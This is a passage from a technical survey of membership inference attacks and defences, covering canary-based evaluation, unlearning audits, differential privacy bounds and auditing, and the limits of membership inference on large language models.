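| Adversarial regularisation, shopping records | 51.6% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
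| Adversarial regularisation, Texas hospital stays | 51.0% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard, locations visited | 50.1% | 68.7% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard, Texas hospital stays | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

The training and test accuracies were enough to show that the reported attack accuracies were too low. The MemGuard model for hospital stays was right on 99.95% of its training records and 51.8% of others, so the accuracy-gap attack must succeed about 74% of the time. The reported 50.3% showed only that the developers' own attacks had failed. According to Song and Mittal, four of those six attacks ignored the defence, and the other two allowed for changed probabilities but did not use MemGuard's method of changing them. The accuracy gap was better evidence than these attacks because MemGuard does not affect it.

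Adversarial regularisation reduced leakage, but no more than early stopping did. On the shopping records, the best attack on the regularised model was right 59.5% of the time, and the model's test accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 59.2% and 76.4% for the early-stopped model.

### Planting records that are easy to expose

Song and Mittal's figures are averages over all records, so they can hide a few badly exposed people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, point out that the TPR at a low FPR has the same weakness. A defence that completely exposes one of 25,000 members raises the TPR by only 0.004 percentage points, and adding well-protected members would make the defence look even safer.

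Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to calculate LiRA's true-positive rate for each image at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The true-positive rate was 99.9% for the most exposed image, compared with about 4% over the whole dataset.

Few developers could train 20,000 models, so they devised a test that needs 64:

1. Set aside 500 of the 50,000 training images and replace them with records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones. These are called canaries. For most defences, they are ordinary images with random wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them.
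2. Train 64 models, each on the other 49,500 images and a random selection of the canaries, so that each canary is in half of the training sets.
3. Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models.
4. Calculate the TPR and FPR from the canaries alone.

This gives 32,000 answers, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 16 false alarms.

Aerni and colleagues adapted the test to each defence. HAMP reports random confidence scores that preserve the model's ranking of the labels, so they attacked it using only the predicted labels for 18 altered copies of each image. Self-supervised learning extracts features without using labels, so mislabelled images would make poor canaries. The researchers instead planted unusual pictures from ImageNet and assumed that the attacker had access to the part of the network that extracts the features.

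SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions, using for each record only the models that did not train on it. Its developers proved that these predictions reveal nothing if the attacker asks only about the record itself. But a mislabelled image can also affect the prediction for a near-duplicate, and the final model learns from that prediction. With mislabelled canaries, the attack found 13.8% of members. It found 52.7% when each canary had a correctly labelled copy that was also in the training set about half the time.

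The table compares standard LiRA on ordinary records with the adapted attacks on canaries, at an FPR of 0.1%. DP-SGD trains a model with differential privacy by limiting each record's influence and adding noise. Aerni and colleagues tuned it for accuracy and used so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was meaningless.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Members found, ordinary records | Members found, canaries |
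|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Training a second model on synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

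RelaxLoss and the high-accuracy version of DP-SGD look equally safe on ordinary records, but on canaries the attack found almost eight times as many members with RelaxLoss as with DP-SGD, even though the RelaxLoss model was less accurate. Training on synthetic images looks safer on ordinary records than any other defence except medium-accuracy DP-SGD, but it is one of the leakiest on canaries.

The canaries are deliberately extreme, so error in earlier evaluations explains at most part of the difference between the last two columns. Even without a defence, the figure rises from 13.4% to 100%. The canaries measure how well a defence protects the most exposed people, but not how many such people a dataset contains. The experiments cover only CIFAR-10. DP-SGD's protection largely disappeared when Aerni and colleagues tuned it for the highest accuracy.

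*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, by contrast, finds that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and argues that using it to measure privacy makes developers give up accuracy for needlessly strong defences. That is a reasonable objection to demanding strong protection for every model, but a weaker reason to prefer another defence in the table, because DP-SGD protected the canaries far better than RelaxLoss, HAMP or MoCo and was also more accurate.

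### When training acts on the measure

In September 2026, *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* reported a similar test with mislabelled canaries, by a group that included two of the same researchers. It compared LiRA, in its offline version, with an attack that scores records without adjusting for their difficulty. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 canaries each attack found at an FPR of 0.1%:

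| Training | Uncalibrated attack | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.4% | 97.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 69.2% |
| DP-SGD | 0.7% | 12.2% |

RelaxLoss cut the uncalibrated attack's TPR by a factor of 22 but LiRA's by less than a third. A developer who ran only the uncalibrated attack would conclude that RelaxLoss protects these records almost as well as DP-SGD. The contrast was smaller on CINIC-10, where RelaxLoss roughly halved the uncalibrated attack's TPR and lowered LiRA's from 91% to 78%.

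Part of the reason is that RelaxLoss controls the average loss of a batch, not how much training on a record changes that record's own loss. A mislabelled image might have a loss of 5 in models trained without it and 1 in models trained with it. If the average training loss is about 0.6, a loss of 1 does not look low, so the loss attack misses the image. An attacker who knows that models trained without the image give it a loss of about 5 can easily recognise it as a member.

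A low loss AUC is some evidence that a model treats members and non-members alike, provided the developer did not try to influence the measure. If the developer trained the model to make the two groups' losses similar, a low value may show only that the training achieved this. The same problem arises with the accuracy gap, and when a developer uses either measure to choose among many candidate models. A high value is still good evidence of a leak.

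A developer can run a better test than the loss attack without training shadow models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* estimates a record's expected output from the model's outputs on similar images that an image generator makes from the original. The best version takes these outputs from a copy of the model saved early in training, before it has memorised much. Against RelaxLoss on CIFAR-10, it found 21.5% of the canaries, about 20 times as many as the uncalibrated attack but less than a third as many as LiRA.

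### Has a model forgotten a deleted record?

A person may ask a developer to remove their record from a trained model. Retraining without the record would do this, but it can take a lot of computation. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get a similar result by adjusting the trained model. Some methods reverse training on the records to be forgotten, which raises the model's loss on them. SCRUB, a more elaborate method, pushes the model's predictions on those records away from the original model's predictions, while keeping its predictions on the remaining records close to the original.

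Researchers often judge whether a model has unlearned records by comparing losses. In the common test that *Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes, they train a simple classifier to separate forgotten records from unseen ones by their losses. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) counts unlearning as a successful defence against an attack if the attacker cannot tell these two groups apart. If the attacker uses only a loss threshold, a loss AUC of 0.5 between the groups would meet that standard.

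Individual records can leak even when the groups match exactly. Suppose the hospital has removed two patients from its readmission model, and two other patients were never in the training set.

| | Loss if the model had never trained on the patient | Loss after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten patient, routine case | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Forgotten patient, unusual case | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Unseen patient, routine case | 0.1 | 0.1 |
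| Unseen patient, unusual case | 2.0 | 2.0 |

After unlearning, both groups have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, so the loss AUC is exactly 0.5. But an attacker who knows what loss each patient should have can identify both forgotten patients, because the model still predicts the unusual case too well and now predicts the routine one too poorly.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, tested for such traces with an attack called U-LiRA. It works like LiRA, except that the "with" curve comes from shadow models that trained on the record and then unlearned it. They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and applied unlearning to each network separately for 40 different sets of 200 images, all from the same class. Half of the resulting 10,240 unlearned models served as shadow models.

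Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simpler attack that used one rule for all records were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or with another leading method, which pushes many of the network's parameters to zero, the simpler attack was right less than 55% of the time. U-LiRA remained much more successful, so the gap between the two attacks was far wider than before unlearning, even though the simpler attack had the advantage of learning its rule from the model it attacked.

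Hayes and colleagues also found that unlearning affected forgotten records very differently. Some became harder to identify and others easier, partly because a model forgets different records at different speeds. A simple version of unlearning that allowed for this by stopping at a separate point for each record did not improve privacy. Both of the leading methods also increased leakage for more than half of the records that were supposed to stay in the model, so one person's deletion request can expose the data of people who did not make one.

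Some later work has adopted the stricter test. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses U-LiRA with 128 shadow models to evaluate its new method, although the measures it describes, the AUC and attack accuracy, are averages. The attack in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) sorts records into unseen, forgotten and retained, while U-LiRA models only the first two groups. However, the newer attack does not yet judge each record separately.

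Testing only the new model can also miss a leak, because the attacker may have had access to the old one. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) compares the two models' confidence scores to identify records that stayed in the training set, which works better than using either model's scores alone.

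## What sets an upper limit on membership leakage?

A successful attack proves that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but testing alone cannot establish an upper limit because a better attack may succeed where others failed, as Song and Mittal showed for MemGuard. An upper limit requires a proof about the training procedure that covers every possible attack.

The standard guarantee of this kind is differential privacy. Take any two training sets that differ in one record, and any set *R* of possible models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if it always satisfies

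P(the first training set gives a model in *R*) ≤ e^ε × P(the second gives a model in *R*) + δ.

δ allows for a small chance of failure, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of training records. Here, "differ in one record" means one record replaces another, but some guarantees instead cover adding or removing a record. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the ε for replacement can be twice as large.

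### Clipping and noise

Developers usually train private neural networks with DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. At each step, the software picks a random batch of records, computes the gradient of each record's loss separately, and shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise, and updates the parameters with the noisy total. The shortening, called clipping, prevents even a very unusual record from moving the total by more than the limit, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The privacy proof adds up the small leakage from each step. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the parameters after every step and knows all the other records.

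Clipping and noise make the model less accurate. Gaucher and colleagues show that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, using the simpler task of publishing averages. When *n* people each have *d* independent attributes, measured in standard deviations, a private method can estimate the averages with an error of about √*d*/*n* per attribute. If *d* is larger than *n*, any method with a much smaller error lets an attacker identify at least one member at a false-positive rate of at most 1/(2*n*). With 1,000 people and 100,000 attributes, the private method's error is about 0.32 standard deviations, ten times the ordinary sampling error of 0.03.

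### From epsilon to the ROC curve

To see what the guarantee means for an attacker, let *R* be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member" about one particular patient. If the patient was in the training set, the chance of getting such a model is the attack's TPR. If another record took the patient's place, it is the FPR. The definition then gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The same argument for the answer "non-member" gives

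1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.27% of members. This limit applies to any attack, including LiRA and future ones. It also applies to each patient separately, however unusual, whereas the accuracy gap and the loss AUC are averages.

Yeom and colleagues used differential privacy to limit the advantage, TPR minus FPR. With δ equal to zero, the first inequality implies that the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) × FPR, and since the FPR cannot exceed 1, it is at most

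e^ε − 1.

No attack can have an advantage above 1, so this bound is empty once ε exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. It is loose because it allows for an FPR of 1, at which the attacker flags everyone and the advantage is zero. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, obtained a tighter bound by adding the two inequalities together. This gives (1 − advantage) × (1 + e^ε) ≥ 2(1 − δ), and therefore

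advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

At an ε of 1, the limit is 0.46. At an ε of 8, it is 0.999, which is almost no limit at all.

Gaussian noise leaks less than the worst procedure with the same ε and δ. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, therefore measure leakage with a different parameter, μ. A procedure has this guarantee if detecting one record's presence is at least as hard as telling apart two Gaussian curves of standard deviation 1 whose means differ by μ. The limit on the ROC curve is then

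TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

For a single number released with Gaussian noise and a δ of 0.00001, an ε of 1 corresponds to a μ of 0.27, and an ε of 8 to a μ of 1.67. The limits are:

| | ε = 1, any procedure (δ = 0) | ε = 1, Gaussian noise | ε = 8, any procedure (δ = 0) | ε = 8, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.24% | 99.97% | 7.7% |

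DP-SGD follows the Gaussian limits only approximately, but they help explain why attacks on privately trained models often do badly even when ε seems too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

### What the guarantee implies for the two measures

The accuracy gap is itself the advantage of an attack, so the limit on advantage also caps the expected gap. The loss AUC is the success rate in Pedersen and colleagues' game of telling a member from a non-member. Swapping the two records changes one record of the training set, so seeing the model can change the odds from even to at most e^ε to 1. If δ is zero, the expected loss AUC is therefore at most

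e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

or 0.73 at an ε of 1. Both limits are averages over training runs, and a single model may exceed them by chance.

A small gap does not imply privacy. Yeom and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the expected generalisation gap equals the average rise in a record's own loss when another record replaces it in the training set. A small gap therefore means only that this effect is small on average, whereas differential privacy requires every effect of every record to be small.

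The "Name and Shame" procedure in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) picks one person from a dataset at random and publishes that person's record. If a hospital did this while also releasing a harmless model trained on 10,000 patients, the accuracy gap would not change, and the published record would give an attacker an average advantage of only about 0.0001. But the chosen patient would be completely exposed, and the procedure would satisfy differential privacy with a finite ε only if δ were at least 0.0001.

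### When training records resemble each other

The limits on the membership game assume that the training records are independent draws from the same population as the non-members. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but if the records are correlated, the others also carry information about it. In the extreme case that Humphries and colleagues describe, all *n* training records are identical. Replacing them all takes *n* changes, so the factor e^ε becomes e^(*n*ε), which is too large to give a useful limit for any realistic *n*. Similarly, if a patient has five records and the guarantee covers one record at a time, the patient's ε can be five times as large.

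Humphries and colleagues proposed a version of the game for such cases, in which the population consists of several groups, such as the patients of different hospitals. The experimenter picks one group, draws all the members from it, and draws the non-members from the others. The attacker does not know which group supplied the members, so guessing without the model is right only half the time. They ran ordinary loss-threshold and shadow-model attacks, which make no deliberate use of the groups, on networks trained with differential privacy.

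When a clustering algorithm split the Adult income data into two very different groups, the attacks had an advantage close to 1 at an ε of 1 or more. The limit for independent records at an ε of 1 is 0.46. More natural differences had smaller effects. Membership was easier to infer when all the members came from one of four hospitals than when the hospitals' records were mixed. In another test, the members were all women and the non-members were half women and half men, with gender deleted from the records. An attack on a model trained with an ε of 0.01 did about as well as an attack on a model trained on a balanced sample without differential privacy.

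Differential privacy still holds in these cases. The model reveals what its training group was like, but it would have revealed nearly the same if any one person had withheld their record. An attacker can still use this to guess a patient's hospital, but adding more noise of the same kind is a poor remedy, because a useful model has to learn about groups. An advantage above the limit is evidence of a faulty guarantee only if members and non-members come from the same population.

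### Testing a claimed epsilon

Proofs can be wrong, and so can the code that is supposed to follow them. An audit checks a guarantee by running the inequality backwards. An attack with a known TPR and FPR shows that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it, and an attack flags 270 of the first group and 10 of the second. The TPR is 27% and the FPR is 1%, so if δ is negligible, the estimate is ln 27, or 3.3. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the low end of the confidence interval for the TPR, about 24.3%, and the high end for the FPR, about 1.8%. With 95% confidence, ε is at least 2.6. This result refutes a claimed ε of 2. It is consistent with a claimed ε of 4 but does not confirm it. Even a perfect attack on these 2,000 models could not prove an ε above 5.6, because zero false positives in 1,000 trials is compatible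 with an FPR of 0.37%.

Few developers can train a large model thousands of times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many models with many planted canaries:

1. Flip a coin for each canary, and add it to the training data if the coin lands heads.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary. If the auditor sees only the starting and final models, the score can be the fall in the canary's loss during training. If the auditor sees every step, it can be a measure of how closely the updates follow the canary's own gradient.
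4. Guess "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses, and find the largest ε that this count rules out.

If δ is zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the same limit as for the loss AUC. The guesses are not independent, because they all concern one model, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses can be treated as if they were, apart from a correction for δ. When ε is 4, the limit is 98.2%. If an auditor makes 10,000 guesses and 98.2% are right, ε is at least 3.87 with 95% confidence.

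Real audits fall further short of the claimed ε. Steinke and colleagues planted 5,000 canaries with artificial gradients in CIFAR-10 training and observed every training step. For claimed ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they could prove only that ε was at least 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. At a claimed ε of 8, the canaries lowered test accuracy from 78% to 76%.

Keinan and colleagues identify three reasons for such shortfalls. The procedure may expose only a few records, as in "Name and Shame". It may leak badly only on rare occasions, which a single run will probably miss. Third, and in their view the main barrier, the canaries' effects interfere with each other. Suppose a procedure publishes only whether the number of patients with some disease is odd or even. Someone who knows every patient's diagnosis but one can work out the last exactly, so the procedure is not differentially private.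 But the auditor, who chose all the records by coin flips, has to guess them all from that one answer, which doesn't help with any of them.

Later methods use more of the information from the same run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps each canary's score as a number instead of reducing it to a guess. It fits one Gaussian curve to the scores of included canaries and another to those of excluded ones, then calculates ε from the two curves. In the earlier example, a TPR of 27% at an FPR of 1% implied an ε of 3.3. If the scores follow Gaussian curves of equal width, the same rates imply a μ of 1.7, which corresponds to an ε of slightly more than 8 when δ is 0.00001.

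Agrawal and colleagues tested their method on training code with a claimed ε of 8, first without errors and then with three deliberate errors. They compared it with the audit of Steinke and colleagues and a 2024 method by Mahloujifar and colleagues. The last three columns show the lower bound from each audit.

| Training code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
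|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects an error only if its bound is above 8. The new method detected all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method detected two, and the original method detected none. The new method needs access to every training step, and its bounds are valid only if the scores are close to Gaussian, as they were in these experiments.

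Audits are least informative when the claimed guarantee is strong. In *Detectability without Interference*, a 2026 study of canary design, one-run audits of CIFAR-10 models gave lower bounds close to zero at an ε of 1, and the bounds varied widely between runs. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) does not randomly choose which records to include in training. Such an audit has to rule out the possibility that members and non-members differed before training.

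### Weaker guarantees for membership alone

Differential privacy protects a record even from an attacker who knows all the other records. Sablayrolles and colleagues point out that most attackers know much less, so a weaker guarantee can be enough to prevent membership inference. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) defines one that requires less noise. It treats the training set as a random part of a larger dataset and limits how well an attacker can tell which part a record was in. The attacker may still learn that a person's record was in the larger dataset, which could be just as sensitive if everyone in it has the same disease. An advantage of such a definition is that it can account for correlations between records, as *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) notes about its own version.

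Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, instead limit the whole ROC curve of attackers they consider realistic. They derive the limit by analysing likelihood-ratio attacks on stochastic gradient descent, and show that adding noise to the updates tightens the limit. They report that this weaker requirement allows better classification accuracy.

These guarantees depend on what the attacker does not know. If an attacker might know nearly all the other records, as in the odd-or-even example, the developer needs differential privacy.

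## Do these measures work on large language models?

The loss AUC of a large language model is usually close to 0.5 when researchers compare training texts with unseen texts from the same source. LiRA detects more leakage in smaller language models, but its predictions about individual texts are unreliable. Leakage is much larger when a developer trains a model repeatedly on a small collection of texts.

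### Texts as records

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss on a text of *n* tokens is the average

−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token *k*, given the tokens before it).

A record can be a passage, a document or a whole collection. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK* that most attacks test passages of at most 256 tokens. They point out that this can weaken the loss attack, because the model usually learned the passage together with the text before it, while the attacker submits it alone.

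Developers typically train a language model for about one epoch, meaning one pass over a large collection of text, whereas they often train image classifiers on every photograph dozens of times. Each text therefore has little chance to affect the language model.

It is also less clear which texts count as members. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that on average 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia passages also appeared in the training set, as did 76.9% of those in unseen computer code. Parts of many "non-members" are therefore in the training set. Conversely, a training text with a few words changed is formally a non-member, even if it still reveals the date of a secret product launch. Duan and colleagues tested such texts by replacing 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones. The loss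 attack flagged only about 2.5% of the altered texts, at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, so it would miss this kind of leak.

### Five scores with little success

Duan and colleagues tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, and cut each text to at most 200 words. In all five attacks, a lower score suggests membership. The last three columns give the AUC for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

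| Attack | Score | Wikipedia | GitHub code | Whole Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | the model's loss | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.513 |
| Reference model | loss minus another language model's loss | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.558 |
| Compression | loss divided by the text's compressed size | 0.524 | 0.690 | 0.515 |
| Neighbouring texts | loss minus the average loss on slightly altered copies | 0.520 | 0.660 | 0.511 |
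| Min-K% probability | average loss on the K% of tokens the model found least likely | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.521 |

The second, third and fourth scores adjust for how predictable a text is. A page that repeats one phrase has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, but it also compresses to a very small size, so dividing the loss by that size raises the page's score.

Min-K% leaves out the tokens that are easy to predict. Suppose a ten-token passage has eight predictable tokens with an average loss of 0.25, plus an unusual surname and a number with losses of 3.9 and 3.0. The loss of the whole passage is 0.89, while the Min-20% score is 3.45. If training on the passage mainly helps the model predict the surname and the number, Min-20% shows the change more clearly. A later version, Min-K%++, also adjusts for the probabilities of the other possible tokens at each position. *Membership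 Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) gives a formula for it that subtracts the mean log-probability from the token's own and divides by the standard deviation.

No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, for any size of model. If the losses on training texts and other texts follow Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation, the loss AUC of 0.513 for the whole Pile means that the average loss was only about 0.05 standard deviations lower on training texts.

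The reference-model attack did best overall, but most of the reference models that Duan and colleagues tried worked poorly. A good reference model should be trained on texts similar to the target model's, with few texts in common. Few such models exist, because developers tend to collect the same public web pages.

### Recognising dates instead of members

Earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8. These studies had no random split of the training data, so they used texts collected after the model's release. The members were texts that the developer had probably used, and the non-members were texts published after the developer had finished collecting data. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set of this kind, the members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

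Duan and colleagues replaced the unseen Wikipedia passages from the Pile with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The loss AUC of the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.516 to 0.680, and the AUC of the reference-model attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The increase came from the new non-members, as in the earlier test with a second collection of medical notes.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) inferred membership without using the language model under attack. On WikiMIA, they extracted every date from a text and classified the text as a member if the latest date was before 2023. This found 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. They also trained a simple classifier on which words each text contained, and it found 94.7% of members when tested on other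 texts.

They did the same for eight published test sets, including these five:

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Without any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at an FPR of 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, all earlier ones against one later month | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
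| Research papers, one month against the next | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the research papers in the fourth row, the rule labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. It never labeled a non-member as a member. Vocabulary differed even between papers written one month apart. Papers from March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from a conference template.

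Meeus and colleagues applied a similar word classifier to six test sets, which more than ten papers had relied on, and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. Because of these differences, nobody can tell how much of the published attacks' success came from the models, though the attacks may have detected more than dates and vocabulary.

Choosing non-members more carefully afterwards can also distort the loss AUC. Duan and colleagues tried to get clean non-members by keeping only unseen texts that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training set. This selected unusual texts, and the loss AUC for biomedical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780.

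The same problem may affect some newer results. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes CAMIA, an attack that uses the context in which the model predicts each token. CAMIA raised the TPR on research papers from 20.11% to 32.00%, at an FPR of 1%, against a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Even 20.11% is surprisingly high, because none of Duan and colleagues' attacks had an AUC above 0.531 on a random split of such papers against a Pythia model of that size. The non-members in the CAMIA test may therefore have been easier to recognise.

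### LiRA on thousands of language models

The weak results on random splits could mean that language models leak little or that the attacks were poor. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this by training over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a set of web texts, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. The largest training sets had about 50 million texts.

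They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack. LiRA compares a text's loss on the target model with its losses on reference models trained with and without that text. In the main experiment, the models trained for one epoch on an amount of text proportional to their number of parameters, a common way to use computation efficiently.

| Parameters | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
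| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Language models therefore leak membership after a single epoch, although the AUC stayed below 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected models of every size to leak similarly, and they cannot fully explain the differences. Training details may be part of the reason. A 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.678 after one epoch in one experiment and 0.573 in another, and they attribute this to different learning rates. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more.

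These models are small by current standards. For larger ones, the cost of training reference models is still the main obstacle to routine audits, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*. Some researchers are looking for other sources of information. For example, *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations and its attention patterns, which describe how it relates tokens to each other.

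### Unstable answers about individual texts

Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA's answer about a given text depends heavily on the training run, although its AUC of 0.68 may suggest that it is often right. For each of 16.8 million texts, they attacked about 64 models that had trained on it and calculated LiRA's probability that the text was a member. The average was 0.543, and a typical text's probability had a standard deviation of 0.143 between models. If these probabilities follow a Gaussian curve, a text with that average and standard deviation would fall below 0.5, and so count as a non-member, in nearly four of every ten models that had trained on it. The final version of *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* describes many individual decisions as indistinguishable from a coin flip.

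Even LiRA's most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked most likely to be members of a 140-million-parameter model's training set, 713 were members and 287 were not. The test covered about 7 million members and as many non-members, so the TPR was about 0.010% at an FPR of 0.004%. Chance would have produced about 500 members, so the attack did find a real difference, but claims that these texts were in the training data would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

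Texts used late in training were generally easier to identify, as were longer texts and those with uncommon words. An easily identified text could still be hard to extract. For the most extractable of the 713 members, an attacker who gave the model the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50.

### Repeated training and fine-tuning

Leakage rose quickly when Hayes and colleagues trained on the same texts more than once. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one epoch on 2.2 million texts, and 0.744 after two epochs on half as many, which is the same total amount of training. A model with 140 million parameters, trained on only 524,000 texts, had an AUC of 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after thirteen.

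In some of these experiments, later epochs had a higher AUC than earlier ones but a lower TPR at very low false-positive rates.

In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished language model further on a smaller, more specialised collection of texts, such as a hospital's notes. Developers often train for several epochs on few texts, the two conditions that raised leakage most in these experiments. Hayes and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their figures do not apply directly to fine-tuned models. But Duan and colleagues note that earlier successful attacks on language models mostly targeted fine-tuned models or models trained for more than ten epochs.

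An attacker may not have texts similar to the fine-tuning collection. In SPV-MIA, an attack described by Wu and Cao, the attacker instead trains a reference model on text generated by the fine-tuned model. The attack then compares how much small changes in a text's wording affect the probabilities the two models assign to it. One weakness is that the generated text may resemble the training texts too closely, so that the reference model partly learns the content it is meant to be trained without.

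The loss AUC is most useful to the developer of a fine-tuned model, who can set aside a random share of the data before training. This makes the comparison between the training data and the held-out data fair, and the leak may be large enough to measure.

### The case against conventional metrics

Baidoo and Diboo (November 2026) argue in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that accuracy and AUC are not enough to evaluate attacks on language models. They are concerned about what they call silent failures, in which members and non-members have nearly the same average loss but differ considerably in the tails of the two distributions. They propose a standard benchmark that uses several measures, treats different types of language model separately and guards against accidental differences between members and non-members.

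The objection to averages is sound, and the unstable decisions behind Hayes and colleagues' AUCs support it. But a better metric would not correct an unfair comparison. On WikiMIA, the classifier that never used a model found 94.7% of members at an FPR of 5%, so reporting the TPR instead of the AUC would have made the false signal look even stronger. Baidoo and Diboo list Hayes and colleagues' data as collected after the fact, but the data came from random splits, so differences in dates or sources cannot explain that study's modest AUCs.

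### Can an attack prove that a text was used?

Authors and publishers want to use membership inference to show that a developer trained on their work, and researchers want to use it to check whether a model was trained on their test questions. Both uses require a known false-positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, by Zhang and colleagues, argues that no one can establish this rate for ordinary texts. Hayes and colleagues cite the paper when they call the problem unresolved.

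Suppose a novelist finds that a model has a low loss on one of her books. To know how unusual this is, she would need copies of the model trained without the book, which only the developer could produce. She could compare the book with novels that the developer cannot have used, but those are probably newer, so a difference in loss might reflect the books' dates rather than whether the model was trained on hers.

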